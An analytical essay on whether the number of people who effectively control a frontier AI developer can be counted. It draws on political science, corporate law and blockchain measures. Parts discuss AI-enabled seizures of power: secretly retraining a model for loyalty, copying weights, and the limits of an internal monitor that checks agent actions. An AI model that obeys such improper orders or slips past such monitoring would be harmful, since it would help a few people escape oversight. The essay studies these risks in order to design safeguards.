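| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Decide as a majority of the foundation's board | 5 | OpenAI's 2025 announcement |

Counts of the people who formally control Anthropic today range from one to seven, and they could all be correct because they measure different things. Votes and board seats can be counted, despite the objection that the number of people in control can't be measured. Listed companies publish both, and journalists worked out most of Anthropic's within a day or two of the filing.

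But a seizure of power depends more on who can retrain a model, copy its weights or assign computing power. The disclosures around Anthropic's listing are precise about other things. The Tech Portal put the company's committed purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Financial Express gave Dario Amodei's exact shareholding. Tom Brown is chief compute officer, but an outsider can't tell from the title whether he could move a large block of computing power to a private project, or who could stop him. Companies don't routinely publish that, or a list of the people who can use their unrestricted models.

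Even an inspector with full access to the company would find some of these counts much easier than others. To show that one person can copy a model's weights alone, the inspector only has to find one who can. To show that nobody can, the inspector has to rule out everyone, and to show that no two people can do it together, the inspector has to rule out every pair. With 5,300 employees, there are about 14 million pairs. In practice, the inspector would examine the access controls and reason about who could get around them. The result would depend on how well the controls work, and a forgotten administrator account could make it wrong. It would therefore be easier to prove that a company had crossed a person-count threshold than to prove that it hadn't.

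Defenders of a threshold can reply that a range is still informative, but it helps only when the whole range falls on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold were ten people, every formal count for Anthropic would be below it, so it wouldn't matter whether the right answer was three or seven. But suppose the threshold were crossed when fewer than four people could decide. A count of the three trustees would cross it, and a count of the four founders wouldn't. Anthropic could report the founders' number and a critic could cite the trustees', and both would be telling the truth. A regulator would therefore have to name the task first.

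The number of people needed for effective control today varies widely with the task. It may take one person to copy a model's weights and hundreds to train its successor. Nobody can estimate the second number well without knowing which staff the company could replace.

Changes over time would be easier to interpret. Suppose a developer reported each year how many people had to work on or approve its largest training run. The figure might be off by half, because the developer could have managed with fewer. But if it fell from 2,000 to 30 in three years under the same counting method, an error of that size wouldn't explain the fall. The regulator still wouldn't know exactly how small a group would suffice, but would have good reason to ask who the 30 were and what any of them could refuse to do.

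## Have other fields managed to count the people in power?

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s over how to tell whether a small group runs a city or a country. Researchers who study dictatorships, share ownership and cryptocurrencies have since tried to answer similar questions with numbers. None of them was writing about AI developers, so the comparisons with AI are this report's. But they all had to deal with the fact that a title or a shareholding doesn't prove that someone can get an order carried out.

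### Dahl's test

The sociologist Floyd Hunter argued in 1953 that a small elite ran Atlanta, and C. Wright Mills argued in 1956 that another ran the United States. The political scientist Robert Dahl answered both in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). He objected that the theory can take a form that is almost impossible to disprove. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to run it, a believer can say that hidden leaders do, and if the hidden leaders don't run it either, that others stand behind them.

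Claims about who effectively controls an AI developer can also be made impossible to disprove. Suppose a critic says that the chief executive runs the company alone, and the company shows that the board overruled her twice last year. The critic can reply that a large investor controlled the board. If a regulator accepted such replies, the company would have no way to prove that it was on the safe side of a person-count threshold.

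Dahl's test has three parts. Someone who claims that an elite rules must first define the supposed elite as a specific group, since otherwise "the elite" could mean whoever won. They must then find a fair sample of important decisions on which the group wanted something different from any other group that might plausibly be in charge. Finally, they must show that the group regularly got its way in those decisions.

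"A few people control AI" fails the first part because it doesn't name the people or the thing they control. A testable version would be that the chief executives of five named developers control how the US government regulates AI. To check it, a researcher would list the decisions on which the five agreed but everyone else disagreed with them, and count how many they won. There may be few such decisions, because rivals often want different rules. Dahl made the related point that a group with great potential power doesn't rule if its members can't agree on how to use it.

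The test is also demanding inside a single company. When OpenAI rehired Sam Altman in November 2023, both its main investor and most of its staff wanted him back, so the episode can't show which of them had the power to bring it about. It is evidence against the theory that the directors ruled OpenAI, but one decision is not a fair sample.

Dahl later studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He concluded that different groups prevailed on different issues and that the city had no ruling elite. In *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science*, Domhoff (2007) objected that researchers can seldom use this method with confidence without historical archives or later revelations from participants and whistleblowers. Politicians claim credit for things they didn't do and obscure what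 they did, so a decision is hard to reconstruct soon after it is made.

In New Haven, for example, some of the evidence about who held power emerged about forty years after the decisions. Dahl shared his interviews with Domhoff in 1975, and Domhoff reanalysed them alongside new interviews and documents that Dahl hadn't had. The papers of the mayor and his main aide became available only in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Domhoff reads them as showing that Yale University did even more to obtain federal money for the city than he had first thought. He isn't a neutral judge of the papers, since he has spent decades arguing that landowners and their allies dominate American cities, but the delay in their release doesn't depend on his interpretation.

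An AI developer's records would allow a much faster study. Teams inside a developer compete for the same chips, and someone decides who gets them. With access to the requests and the results, a researcher could collect a sample of contested decisions within a year and see whose preferences regularly prevailed. Outsiders rarely have that access, though lawsuits or leaks may reveal parts of the record.

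Hunter's method took less work. He asked knowledgeable people in Atlanta whom they considered powerful, then interviewed the people they named. Dahl's allies dismissed this as a study of reputations. According to Domhoff, later research on Atlanta that did examine decisions largely vindicated Hunter, and elsewhere the results of different methods usually, though not always, overlapped considerably. His website, Who Rules America?, also reports that studies of reputations and of decisions pointed to the same people in other places. A regulator could borrow Hunter's method by asking thirty employees, in confidence, who could get a training run started despite objections. The answers would be opinions, but if twenty-five people gave the same two names, the regulator would know whom to look at next.

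None of this solves the main problem with using Dahl's test as a warning, which is that it identifies a group only after the group has got its way many times. A person-count threshold is supposed to warn about people who could do something they haven't done yet, such as secretly retraining a model to be loyal to them. Once there is a fair sample of such decisions to test, the warning comes too late.

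### Decisions that nobody makes

In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that Dahl had seen only one face of power, because people also have power if they can keep a subject from coming up for decision. Bachrach and Baratz called this "nondecision-making", and it can work through a community's values and myths as well as its institutions and procedures.

Suppose the security staff at an AI developer want a rule that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights, but never propose it because they know the chief executive hates the idea. The board's minutes would show no dispute, so a researcher applying Dahl's test would find nothing to study, even though the chief executive had won without doing anything. The executives of the fictional Apex AI had a similar advantage over their government council, because their software drafted most of the proposals the council considered.

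This is a fair criticism of Dahl, but it makes counting harder. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that nobody had turned the nondecision into a useful tool of analysis. He also thought the term conflated covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community works. A headcount can include a chief executive who keeps the security staff quiet by warning their manager. But if the staff keep quiet because everyone at the company assumes it can't delay, there may be nobody to count, even though the rule is missing in both cases.

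An investigator can look for evidence of agenda control in drafts that never reached the board and in interviews with people who abandoned a proposal. But the most effective agenda control leaves no drafts, and the investigator has to know which proposals to ask about.

### How many supporters does a dictator need?

Selectorate theory comes closer to a person count than anything else in the study of government. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, two of the theory's creators, describe a leader who depends on a winning coalition of *W* supporters, drawn from a larger pool of size *S* called the selectorate. If *W* is small, the leader can survive by giving private rewards to a few people. As *W* grows, it becomes cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone, such as good public services. Leaders prefer a small coalition drawn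 from a large selectorate because each supporter is then easy to replace.

The winning coalition contains the people a leader needs to stay in office, so it differs slightly from the smallest sufficient group, which contains the people needed for a particular task. A chief executive might need the goodwill of hundreds of employees to keep the job but only one engineer's help to copy a model's weights. The two numbers converge when the leader's supporters would depose the leader for attempting the task.

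*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) tested the theory by scoring each country's institutions from existing data, without counting any coalition's members. A country earned points for having a non-military government, for example, or for opening the post of chief executive to competition. Dividing the points by the maximum gave a score from 0 to 1, in steps of a quarter. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of any group supports the leader, and two dictatorships with the same institutions get the same score even if one ruler needs the support of five generals and the other needs fifty.

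*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2006) points out that the book itself called these measures "crude and primitive". The paper's more serious complaint was about the statistics. Coalition scores had a correlation of 0.8 with a standard measure of democracy, so anyone claiming that coalition size matters has to separate its effect from that of democracy in general. The book tried to do this by first using the coalition score to predict how democratic each country was, then controlling only for the part of democracy that the score couldn't predict.

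The flaw takes only a little algebra to see. Suppose that an outcome *y*, such as government spending, depends on the coalition score *W* and on democracy *D*, and that *D* itself moves with *W*:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W + \beta_2 D + \varepsilon, \qquad D = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 W + \nu$$

If the control is the leftover part ν instead of *D*, the coefficient that the regression estimates for *W* is no longer β<sub>1</sub>. It becomes

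$$\beta_1 + \gamma_1 \beta_2$$

The extra term attributes everything coalition size shares with democracy to coalition size. Leaving democracy out altogether would have produced the same error.

Clarke and Stone reran the book's regressions with the usual control variables. In the original analysis of government spending, the coefficient on coalition size was 2.32, which supported the theory. The corrected coefficient was −4.47, meaning that larger coalitions were associated with less spending. Of 17 results in the book's chapter on economic growth, 11 lost statistical significance or reversed direction, and Clarke and Stone judged that only four still supported the theory. In the chapter on public services, a larger share of the supportive results survived (31 of 53), although 18 of those shrank by at least half.

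Researchers could make the same mistake with a headcount for AI developers. Developers that few people can direct will probably also be the most automated, and perhaps the furthest ahead. If they turned out to be more dangerous, a researcher would have to work out whether the small number of people was the reason. Clarke and Stone's spending regression used 2,373 observations, but there are only a few frontier developers, and none has used its AI to seize a country. Nobody can yet test statistically whether a headcount predicts such a seizure.

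Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who developed the theory, later rebuilt the measure in *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022). They used indicators from V-Dem, a project that rates countries' political institutions in far more detail. They then compared how well the new score and eight common measures of regime type predicted 30 measures of what governments provide. That is a sensible way to choose between scores, but a score can predict what governments provide without measuring how many supporters a ruler needs.

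Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, add up the population shares of the ethnic groups represented in power. Unlike the older score, the result is a proportion of real people, but it can be far too large. A president who gives one ministry to a member of a group containing a third of the population doesn't necessarily need that third's support. The corporate version of this error would be to count all 2,000 employees of a research division because its director sits on the executive committee.

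Even an accurate count of the people in power may not be enough. A V-Dem policy brief summarises research arguing that a regime's survival depends on the diversity of its supporters as well as their number. Three executives who owe their careers to the same founder check each other less than three people from different institutions do, even though the count is three in both cases.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's work on threats is another reason to be cautious about the record of open conflicts. They estimated the risks of revolution and of a coup from conditions such as the leader's health and the state of the economy. These estimates predicted changes in political institutions at least as well as actual revolts and coups did. The researchers attribute this to leaders acting first. A leader who expects a coup purges disloyal supporters, so the coup never happens and the coalition gets smaller.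 If company leaders behave similarly, the number of people who can refuse an order might fall just when a leader expects them to refuse, without any public dispute.

### Is it the party or the strongman?

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz instead asked how far power in dictatorships had shifted from the ruling group to the leader personally. This can change while the type of regime stays the same, as it did in the Soviet Union. The Communist Party ruled under both Joseph Stalin and Nikita Khrushchev, but Stalin died in office after killing many of his senior colleagues, while Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out in 1964. A classification that recorded only "one-party state" would not show the change, much as market share does not show a change in who runs a firm.

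The personalism index uses eight yes-or-no questions about each dictatorship in each year from 1946 to 2010. Some are about the party, such as whether the leader controls appointments to its executive committee and whether that committee does anything except approve the leader's decisions. Others are about force, such as whether the leader personally controls the security services or has set up a new armed unit outside the regular army. A statistical model combines the answers into a score between 0 and 1. A dictatorship with a strong party can still score low if other party leaders can say no to the dictator.

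Dictatorships that score as highly personalist on the index are less likely to give way to democracy when they collapse, and they more often end violently. This suggests the index measures something real, although the coders worked mostly from histories of regimes whose fate was already known, which may have influenced their answers.

It isn't a headcount, and a high score doesn't reveal whether the leader depends on two people or twenty. But of all these measures it may be the easiest to adapt, because it asks about things that people inside an organisation can observe. The equivalent questions for an AI developer might include these:

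- Does the chief executive personally choose the people who control access to model weights?
- Is there a technical team that reports only to the chief executive and is outside the usual security reviews?
- Has the board or a safety committee blocked anything important in the past two years?
- Have people who refused an instruction kept their jobs?

Journalists and former employees can sometimes answer the last two questions, and an auditor could answer all four without working out the exact size of the smallest sufficient group. The answers would be rough, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one, because there are too few developers to estimate the weights with a statistical model.

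### Following the shares

Researchers can also trace control through ownership, and *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods. One family of methods measures how often a shareholder's vote would be decisive. Suppose three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 percent of a company. Any two of them have a majority, so all three are equally likely to be decisive despite their unequal holdings, and the smallest group that can win a vote has two members.

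Another group of methods traces control through chains of companies, as the US merger rules do. In the best-known study of this kind, Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston traced the ownership of 43,060 multinational companies in 2011. They found that 737 shareholders held 80 percent of the control over the companies' total value. A tightly connected core of 147 companies, most of them financial institutions, held almost 40 percent of that control and owned most of one another's shares.

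This falls well short of proving that 147 companies run the world economy, though newspapers reported it as proof. Many of the largest holders were fund managers that looked after shares for their clients and may have had little interest in telling companies what to do. Overlapping holdings also don't show that the 147 acted together, which was Dahl's earlier point about unity. The ownership data were from 2007, so the list still included Lehman Brothers, which had gone bankrupt three years before the study appeared.

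The study also doesn't give a count of people, since most of its top holders were companies. Counting people would mean working out who makes decisions inside each of the 147 companies. For AI developers, ownership data are good when the company is listed and less complete when it is private. But a method that infers control from ownership could be badly wrong about a company like Anthropic, where the founders' controlling vote doesn't depend on how much of the company they own.

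### Counting keys

The closest match to the smallest sufficient group comes from cryptocurrencies. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many separate computers maintain, and on Bitcoin anyone with more than half of the computing power could block or reverse recent transactions. Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed the Nakamoto coefficient in 2017 to show how close a system is to that danger. It is the smallest number of participants who together have more than half of the relevant resource. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the largest participant's share, *p*<sub>2</sub> the second largest and so on, it is

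$$N = \min\{\,m : p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_m > 0.5\,\}$$

For the five invented AI firms with equal shares, the coefficient is three, and it falls to two after the merger.

The data are excellent compared with those for the other measures. Blockchains are public, and anyone can estimate the shares from recent activity, often within a day. But the participants are accounts or organisations, and one person can control several. Suppose a blockchain has seven participants with 20, 15, 15, 15, 15, 10 and 10 percent. The four largest are needed to pass half, so the coefficient is four. If one person secretly runs three of the accounts with 15 percent, that person has 45 percent and needs only one other participant's help, so the true number is two.

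The coefficient can also count too few people. Much of Bitcoin's computing power belongs to miners who join pools, and the coefficient usually treats each pool as one participant. A pool's operator can misuse the miners' computing power for a while, but the miners can leave when they notice. How many people control the pool therefore depends on how quickly the miners would notice.

AI developers have something similar to blockchain data in their access systems, which record who may copy weights or start a training run, and whose approval each action needs. These records are private, but they already exist and an auditor could read them. Someone with two accounts could approve their own request, so the auditor would have to match accounts to people. Employers can do this far more easily than blockchain analysts, because they know whom they hired.

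AI agents make it harder to match records to people. If a developer gives an agent its own account and lets it approve requests, the records may show two approvals where only one person was involved. Whether the agent is a real second check depends on who can change its instructions. An auditor who counted the agent as a person would overcount the people involved in the situation that a person-count threshold is meant to catch.

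### Rough, and usually late

Other fields have partly succeeded in measuring who holds power. The Nakamoto coefficient works well as a count of accounts, the personalism index distinguishes dictators whom their colleagues can restrain from those they can't, and even the disputed studies of American cities often agreed about whom to investigate. Sceptics are right that no field has produced a reliable, exact count of the people with effective control, but a regulator could learn a good deal from knowing that the number was closer to three than to three hundred.

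The number of people in power is better described as measurable only roughly and late, and for a warning system the lateness is the more serious fault. An archive that opens after forty years is too late to serve as a warning, and even four-year-old ownership data would miss an automation programme that took two years. The delay arose mostly because outsiders had to wait for evidence that insiders already had. Access records, by contrast, are available the same day to anyone the developer allows to see them.

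With better access, an auditor could learn from a log that two people are able to copy the weights, and a regulator could act on that before anyone misused them. But the log wouldn't show whether thirty engineers would refuse an order that nobody has given yet. The auditor would have to judge that from indirect signs, such as what happened to the last person who refused.

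## Isn't one person in charge of a company perfectly ordinary?

If an auditor establishes that one person can direct an AI developer, the developer could reply that this is a chief executive's job, and that an alarm that goes off at most companies is useless. This objection comes from economists and company lawyers who were writing about ordinary firms, not person-count thresholds. It still applies to such a threshold, because the threshold treats a small number of people in control as a bad sign.

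### Why firms have bosses

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets coordinate people so well, and answered that using a market is costly. A manufacturer who bought each hour of work separately would have to find out the going price and negotiate a contract every time. It is cheaper to hire someone once and pay them a wage to follow instructions. That worker then changes departments because a manager tells them to, not because prices have changed. If Coase was right, firms are useful because managers can command workers, and a rule that treats command as a warning sign would flag every firm.

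The law also concentrates authority. *Influence Without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) explains that US state laws make the board a corporation's main decision-making body and give it almost unlimited power over strategy. Boards hand daily management to a chief executive. In some companies, one shareholder also chooses the board. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has more than 80 percent of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, but only about 42 percent of the economic stake. It also found that about 35 percent of US companies that went public in 2025 had unequal voting rights, up from about 10 percent in 2000.

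There is a respectable case for such arrangements. Independent directors usually own little of the company, so they gain little if a risk succeeds but may be sued if it fails. De Fontenay argues in *Shareholder Control and the Delaware Dilemma* that a controlling shareholder with a large stake has more reason to look for good ideas and can act on them faster. Companies with unequal votes also don't look especially like dictatorships. In Adams and Ferreira's data, the boards of these companies have more founders but otherwise differ little from other boards, and their chief executives don't seem to stay in office longer than others.

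### Nine hundred alarms

Unequal voting shares are the narrowest place to start in estimating how many companies a rule that counted only people would flag. In February 2026, about 8 percent of S&P 500 companies had them, as did 9.4 percent of those in the broader Russell 3000, according to Freshfields' *Evolving Considerations for Multi-Class Share Structures* (2026).

But a shareholder can control a company without special shares. On the Council of Institutional Investors' podcast episode *Controllers Unbound with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel*, the two law professors said they had counted more than 900 controlled public companies in the United States. They count a company as controlled if someone can decide shareholder votes in practice, and 30 percent of the shares may be enough for that. Ritter's *The Number of Operating Companies Listed on Nasdaq and the NYSE* reports 3,657 domestic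 operating companies on US exchanges at the end of 2025. By these counts, about a quarter of listed companies are controlled, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same companies.

Four listed companies build frontier AI and have concentrated control: Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. Even if all four are among the 900, the share of alarms that would have nothing to do with frontier AI is

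$$\frac{900 - 4}{900} \approx 99.6\%$$

If there were ten frontier developers instead of four, the share would still be 98.9 percent. The false alarms would include Nike and Airbnb, two of Bebchuk's examples of controlled companies.

The figure of 900 is too high in one respect, because some controllers are organisations. In *Governance Trends for Sponsor-Backed IPOs* (2026), Freshfields reviewed 86 companies that went public between 2021 and 2025 with the backing of investment firms, and found that 90 percent remained controlled companies afterwards. Several partners may have to agree before an investment firm uses its votes, so not all of these companies have a single person in charge.

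In other respects the figure is far too low. It leaves out private companies, where a controlling owner is normal, and counts listed companies only when one shareholder is in control. If the threshold were ten people, a board would need at least 18 members for its majority to reach ten. Few boards are that big, so the rule would flag nearly every listed company in the country.

A defender can fairly reply that nobody has proposed such a rule. A person-count threshold also requires a stated amount of AI capability, which Nike doesn't meet. But a stronger version of the objection survives. Between one and five people formally control each of the leading developers, depending on the company and how they are counted. If all of these companies always meet the threshold, a regulator can't use it to decide which one to worry about, or when.

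### What staff can refuse

The defender needs to show that a chief executive whom people serve is in a different position from one whom AI systems serve. Coase's theory helps, because in it an employee agrees to follow instructions only within limits set by the contract. He added in a footnote that a contract without limits would be voluntary slavery, and cited a legal authority who thought such a contract void. Staff can refuse an order that falls outside the contract's limits, report it or resign.

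This matters more when a project needs many people. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Their leaders have to persuade a large workforce to cooperate, whereas a leader with obedient AI systems might not have to.

The Manhattan Project is an awkward example, though, because most of its workers didn't know they were building a bomb and so couldn't object to it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who did know, left in 1944 on grounds of conscience, and the work went on without him. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition urging restraint in using the bomb, but it didn't reach President Truman before Hiroshima. The project needed the labour of 130,000 people, but far fewer knew enough to have a reason to withhold it. A count of the people who can act as a check on a developer should likewise leave out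 staff who don't know what their work is for.

Employees who do know about a project have sometimes got the company to drop it. In 2018 Google had a contract with the US Defense Department, called Project Maven, to build software that recognised objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to end it, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

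Only about one in twenty employees signed. Google could probably have found enough willing engineers among the rest, so the protesters weren't necessary to the project. They seem to have won because Google was competing for scarce AI researchers and didn't want to drive them away. Staff can therefore restrain a leader who could manage without them, as long as losing them would harm the company. The size of the smallest sufficient group doesn't measure that kind of influence.

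Their success didn't last, either. Other contractors continued the Pentagon's project. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, is hard to use as evidence either way, because by September Anthropic's chief executive was himself calling for developers to coordinate on pacing the frontier. Since he agreed with the staff, the episode doesn't show whether they could have stopped him.

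Automation would weaken protests like the one over Project Maven, just as it would have weakened the OpenAI staff's threat to resign in 2023.

### How far the replacement has gone

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). It rates research and development tasks on a scale from zero (no AI involvement) to five (AI works with no human in the loop). At level four, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI does most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, and a person supervises.

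Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 percent of the work was at level three or above, where the AI does at least large pieces under close direction. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees.

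A human still supervises the work that Claude "leads", as Campbell (2026) noted in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The 26 percent is therefore not the share of staff whose refusal no longer matters. Anthropic also made the measurement itself, and there is no standard method for it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentioned the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

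Other evidence suggests that people still make the important choices. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. These were users in general, not Anthropic's researchers. The Decoder reported that human review of code had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. In an internal survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that a recent model had quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

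An outside review gives reason for caution about what Anthropic concludes from such surveys. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's February case on the risks of automated research and judged that the case didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a staff survey was weak evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

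The more serious problem for a person-count threshold is that the percentage of work automated can be a poor guide to how many people a leader needs. Suppose a training run takes ten teams of 30 people, no team can do another's job, and nobody is replaceable. The chief executive needs all 300 people to cooperate. If obedient AI systems replace nine of the teams, 90 percent of the work is automated, but the remaining 30 people can still stop the run until AI replaces them too.

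| Share of the work automated | Smallest sufficient group, including the chief executive |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 301 |
| 50 percent | 151 |
| 90 percent | 31 |
| 100 percent | 1 |

A company could report that AI led nearly all of its research while a few dozen specialists still had a veto. Those specialists could lose their veto within months with barely any change in the percentage the company reports. A regulator would learn more by asking which steps still need a person and what would happen if that person refused.

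The agents might also refuse, and Anthropic's automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human. Such monitoring may well catch an agent that departs from its instructions. But we can't tell from the published figures whether it would catch an agent following an improper instruction from the company's leadership, which is the case a person-count threshold is about.

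On this evidence, AI is well on its way to replacing staff, but nobody can do without them yet. That partly supports the objection, since a chief executive of a frontier developer in late 2026 still looks more like an ordinary executive than like the head of an obedient AI workforce. But The Decoder reported that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and the index rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

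### Requiring several conditions at once

A combined trigger can use this difference between executives. It might sound an alarm only if a company had AI above a stated level, if the effective count (the number of people who could carry out a named task with that AI) was below a stated number, and if no outside body could see the task in time to intervene.

Each added condition removes a large number of false alarms:

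| Rule | Companies that would cross it |
|---|---|
| A majority of the board is fewer than ten people | Nearly all of the 3,657 listed companies |
| One shareholder, or a group acting together, controls the votes | More than 900 |
| Five people or fewer have formal control, and the company builds frontier AI | Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| The company builds frontier AI, and fewer than ten people could train a new model without anyone else's help | Probably none yet |

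The last row answers most of the objection. A company whose chief executive had ordinary authority over thousands of staff whose work it needed wouldn't cross the threshold, however many votes its founder held. An alarm would also be informative, because it would show that a company previously on the safe side had crossed the threshold. The answer still depends on the task, since one person may already be able to copy a model's weights.

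Company law already has a test of this kind. Delaware, where most controlled US companies are incorporated, changed its definition of a controlling shareholder in a 2025 law, SB 21. Under the new definition, anyone with a majority of the votes still counts. A shareholder with at least a third but less than a majority counts only if they have managerial authority over the company. A shareholder with less than a third counts only if they have the right to choose most of the board, however much influence they have in practice. According to Bishop and colleagues, the previous standard was flexible, so investors couldn't be sure whether a court would later decide that they had been in control.

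The new definition is more certain, but it may exclude someone who has great influence in practice. In 2024 a Delaware court found that Musk had controlled Tesla in setting his own pay, although he held only about 22 percent of the shares. The state's supreme court reversed the judgment in December 2025. Under the new definition, his stake would be too small to count as control in the first place. In 2025, when he asked for more control at Tesla, he said that he didn't "feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted". A combined trigger with a similar cut-off for votes could miss a leader who had both great practical influence and machines that could replace the staff.

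Every extra condition also gives a company another way to stay below the threshold. It could hire an auditor who never objects, or fill the approval list with ten people who all owe their jobs to the founder. Bishop and colleagues, who interviewed ten leading corporate lawyers, discuss gamesmanship around Delaware's one-third line. Reducing false alarms will usually mean missing more real cases, and missing a seizure of power is much worse than conducting an unnecessary audit. If crossing the threshold had only a mild consequence, such as a request for information, dropping a condition would be justified.

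### Where to draw the line on capability

Someone still has to decide how much AI is enough. The answer depends on whether the systems can replace the people who might refuse. A model that is excellent at mathematics but needs 200 engineers to keep it running would matter less than a less impressive model that could do those engineers' jobs.

The line also has to apply to systems that the company hasn't released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, argues that some of the most advanced systems may never leave the companies that build them. The report covers only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, partly to avoid hindering innovation. A capability test based on public products would detect an unreleased system too late, or not at all.

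No one can yet say how capable AI would have to be for a company to do without its staff, so the test could be a practical one. Once a year, a developer might have to attempt part of a training run with most of the usual team absent, while an auditor recorded where the work stopped. This would be expensive and would miss people whose help was needed only occasionally, but it would directly measure how much the developer depended on its staff. The auditor would have to keep the results from the chief executive, because they would show whom to replace next.

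### Would the rule punish good management?

Using fewer people to do the same work is normally a sign that a company is well run. Adams and Ferreira used Claude for all the scraping, matching and merging behind their database of 3,290 stock market listings, and checked the results by hand. Nobody should mind that two professors could do this without many assistants. Under a person-count threshold, a similar improvement at a frontier developer would be a reason for official attention.

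Studies of controlled companies don't settle how much this would cost. MSCI's *How Ownership Can Shape Outcomes* found that, after allowing for size, sector and market, controlled firms returned less to shareholders over five and ten years than firms with widely spread ownership. The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found the reverse over the same periods for Russell 3000 companies with several classes of shares. Adams and Ferreira reviewed two decades of research and call the evidence on value inconclusive. All of these comparisons are about who holds the votes, and a founder could keep the same votes while the company still needed the help of thousands of employees.

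The burden on the company would depend mostly on what it had to do after the alarm. Rehiring thousands of engineers to supervise machines that had taken over their jobs would be absurd. Requiring an independent person to approve a few actions, such as copying the weights or training a model outside the logged systems, would be much less burdensome. Each approver brings back some of the bargaining that Coase thought firms existed to avoid, which is a good reason to keep the list short and leave the rest of management alone.

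Some efficient companies would still have a fair complaint. A start-up might reach the frontier with nine people and many agents, without ever having dismissed anyone or taken away anybody's veto. Its founders may be admirable. It would cross a threshold of ten on its first day, while a wasteful rival with 3,000 employees would not. Defenders of a threshold should accept this result, because nine people with such a system could misuse it without asking anyone else. The danger is the same whether they replaced 3,000 colleagues or never hired them.

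## Would counting people mean prying into private decisions?

To find out that nine people can run a start-up's best model without help, an inspector would need to know who holds which permissions, who can overrule whom, and perhaps how the company has treated engineers who refused orders. Business groups have complained about this kind of intrusion when governments set up registers of company owners, and AI developers have raised similar worries about outside evaluators. Neither group was discussing a person-count threshold, but their complaints still apply to one, because applying it would require more sensitive facts than an ownership register does.

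There are four separate complaints. Employees could lose personal privacy if officials kept files on them. Rivals or hackers could learn trade secrets and details of a company's security. Reporting costs money, and work might have to wait for an official's approval. Finally, the state would learn whom to pressure inside the company.

People who worry about seizures of power should be the most concerned about a map of who controls AI models. Suppose four engineers can jointly copy a model's weights. An auditor could use a list of their names to see that the company relies on very few people, but a president who wanted the model for himself could use it to decide whom to threaten or replace. Forethought names heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so a warning system that gave one of them such a list could help cause the kind of coup it was meant to prevent.

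### Registers of owners

Several laws already require finding out who is behind a company. Since 2016 most British companies have had to identify their "people with significant control" and file the names with Companies House, the national registrar. Someone qualifies by holding more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, by having the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or by having, or actually using, "significant influence or control" in some other way.

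Under the official guidance on that last test, control means being able to direct what the company does, and significant influence means being able to ensure that it generally does what the person wants. One example is a founder who has sold most of their shares but whose voting advice the other shareholders almost always follow. That is close to effective control, but the guidance also lists roles that don't normally count on their own, including managing director and ordinary employee. The register would therefore usually leave out both the engineer who can copy the weights and a chief executive without a large stake.

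Anyone can search the British register for free. After objections, the public version leaves out home addresses and full dates of birth, and someone at serious risk of violence can ask to have more hidden. Companies on the main stock markets are mostly exempt because other rules make them disclose large shareholders.

For years the register was also unreliable, because Companies House had little power to check what people filed. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 children under the age of two listed as controllers. A 2023 law let the registrar query and reject filings, and identity checks became compulsory in November 2025, with a year's grace for people already on the register. These checks should remove false entries of that kind, but they can't show that a real adult isn't fronting for someone else.

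In November 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that opening registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Authorities kept their access, and the EU's 2024 rules also give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. The court objected to unlimited public access, which a threshold that counts people doesn't need.

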